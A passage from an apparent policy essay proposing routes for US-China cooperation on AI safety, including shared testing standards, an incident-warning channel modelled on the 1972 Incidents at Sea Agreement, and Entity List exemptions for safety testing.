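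This route avoids some of the problems Triolo describes, because the two governments don't need to agree on every step. It would also give Chinese companies an early view of a likely requirement, a modest reward for taking part. But it would be slow, judging by how far TC260's filing standard still lags behind its own framework on frontier risk.

Experts in the technical bodies could also agree on what the incident channel lacks: categories of incident, the facts a warning should contain, and how serious a problem must be before one side calls the other. Graylin's contacts mentioned a similar arrangement, the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, in which the American and Soviet navies agreed on signals and rules for avoiding collisions while remaining rivals. CNCERT, China's cybersecurity emergency center, would be a natural choice to handle calls on the Chinese side.

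Asia Society says that US officials, including those from CAISI, have not engaged seriously with China's AI safety community. The Entity List is another obstacle to engagement, because it has included the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a member of CnAISDA, since 2025. Washington could exempt safety testing from the list's restrictions without removing the academy, much as it already lets American companies share some technology with listed organizations for work on technical standards.

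Other governments could start sooner, since Shanghai AI Lab used British testing software without a summit. A British or Singaporean institute could develop the first shared test with the Lab, and American officials could decide later whether to recognize the results.
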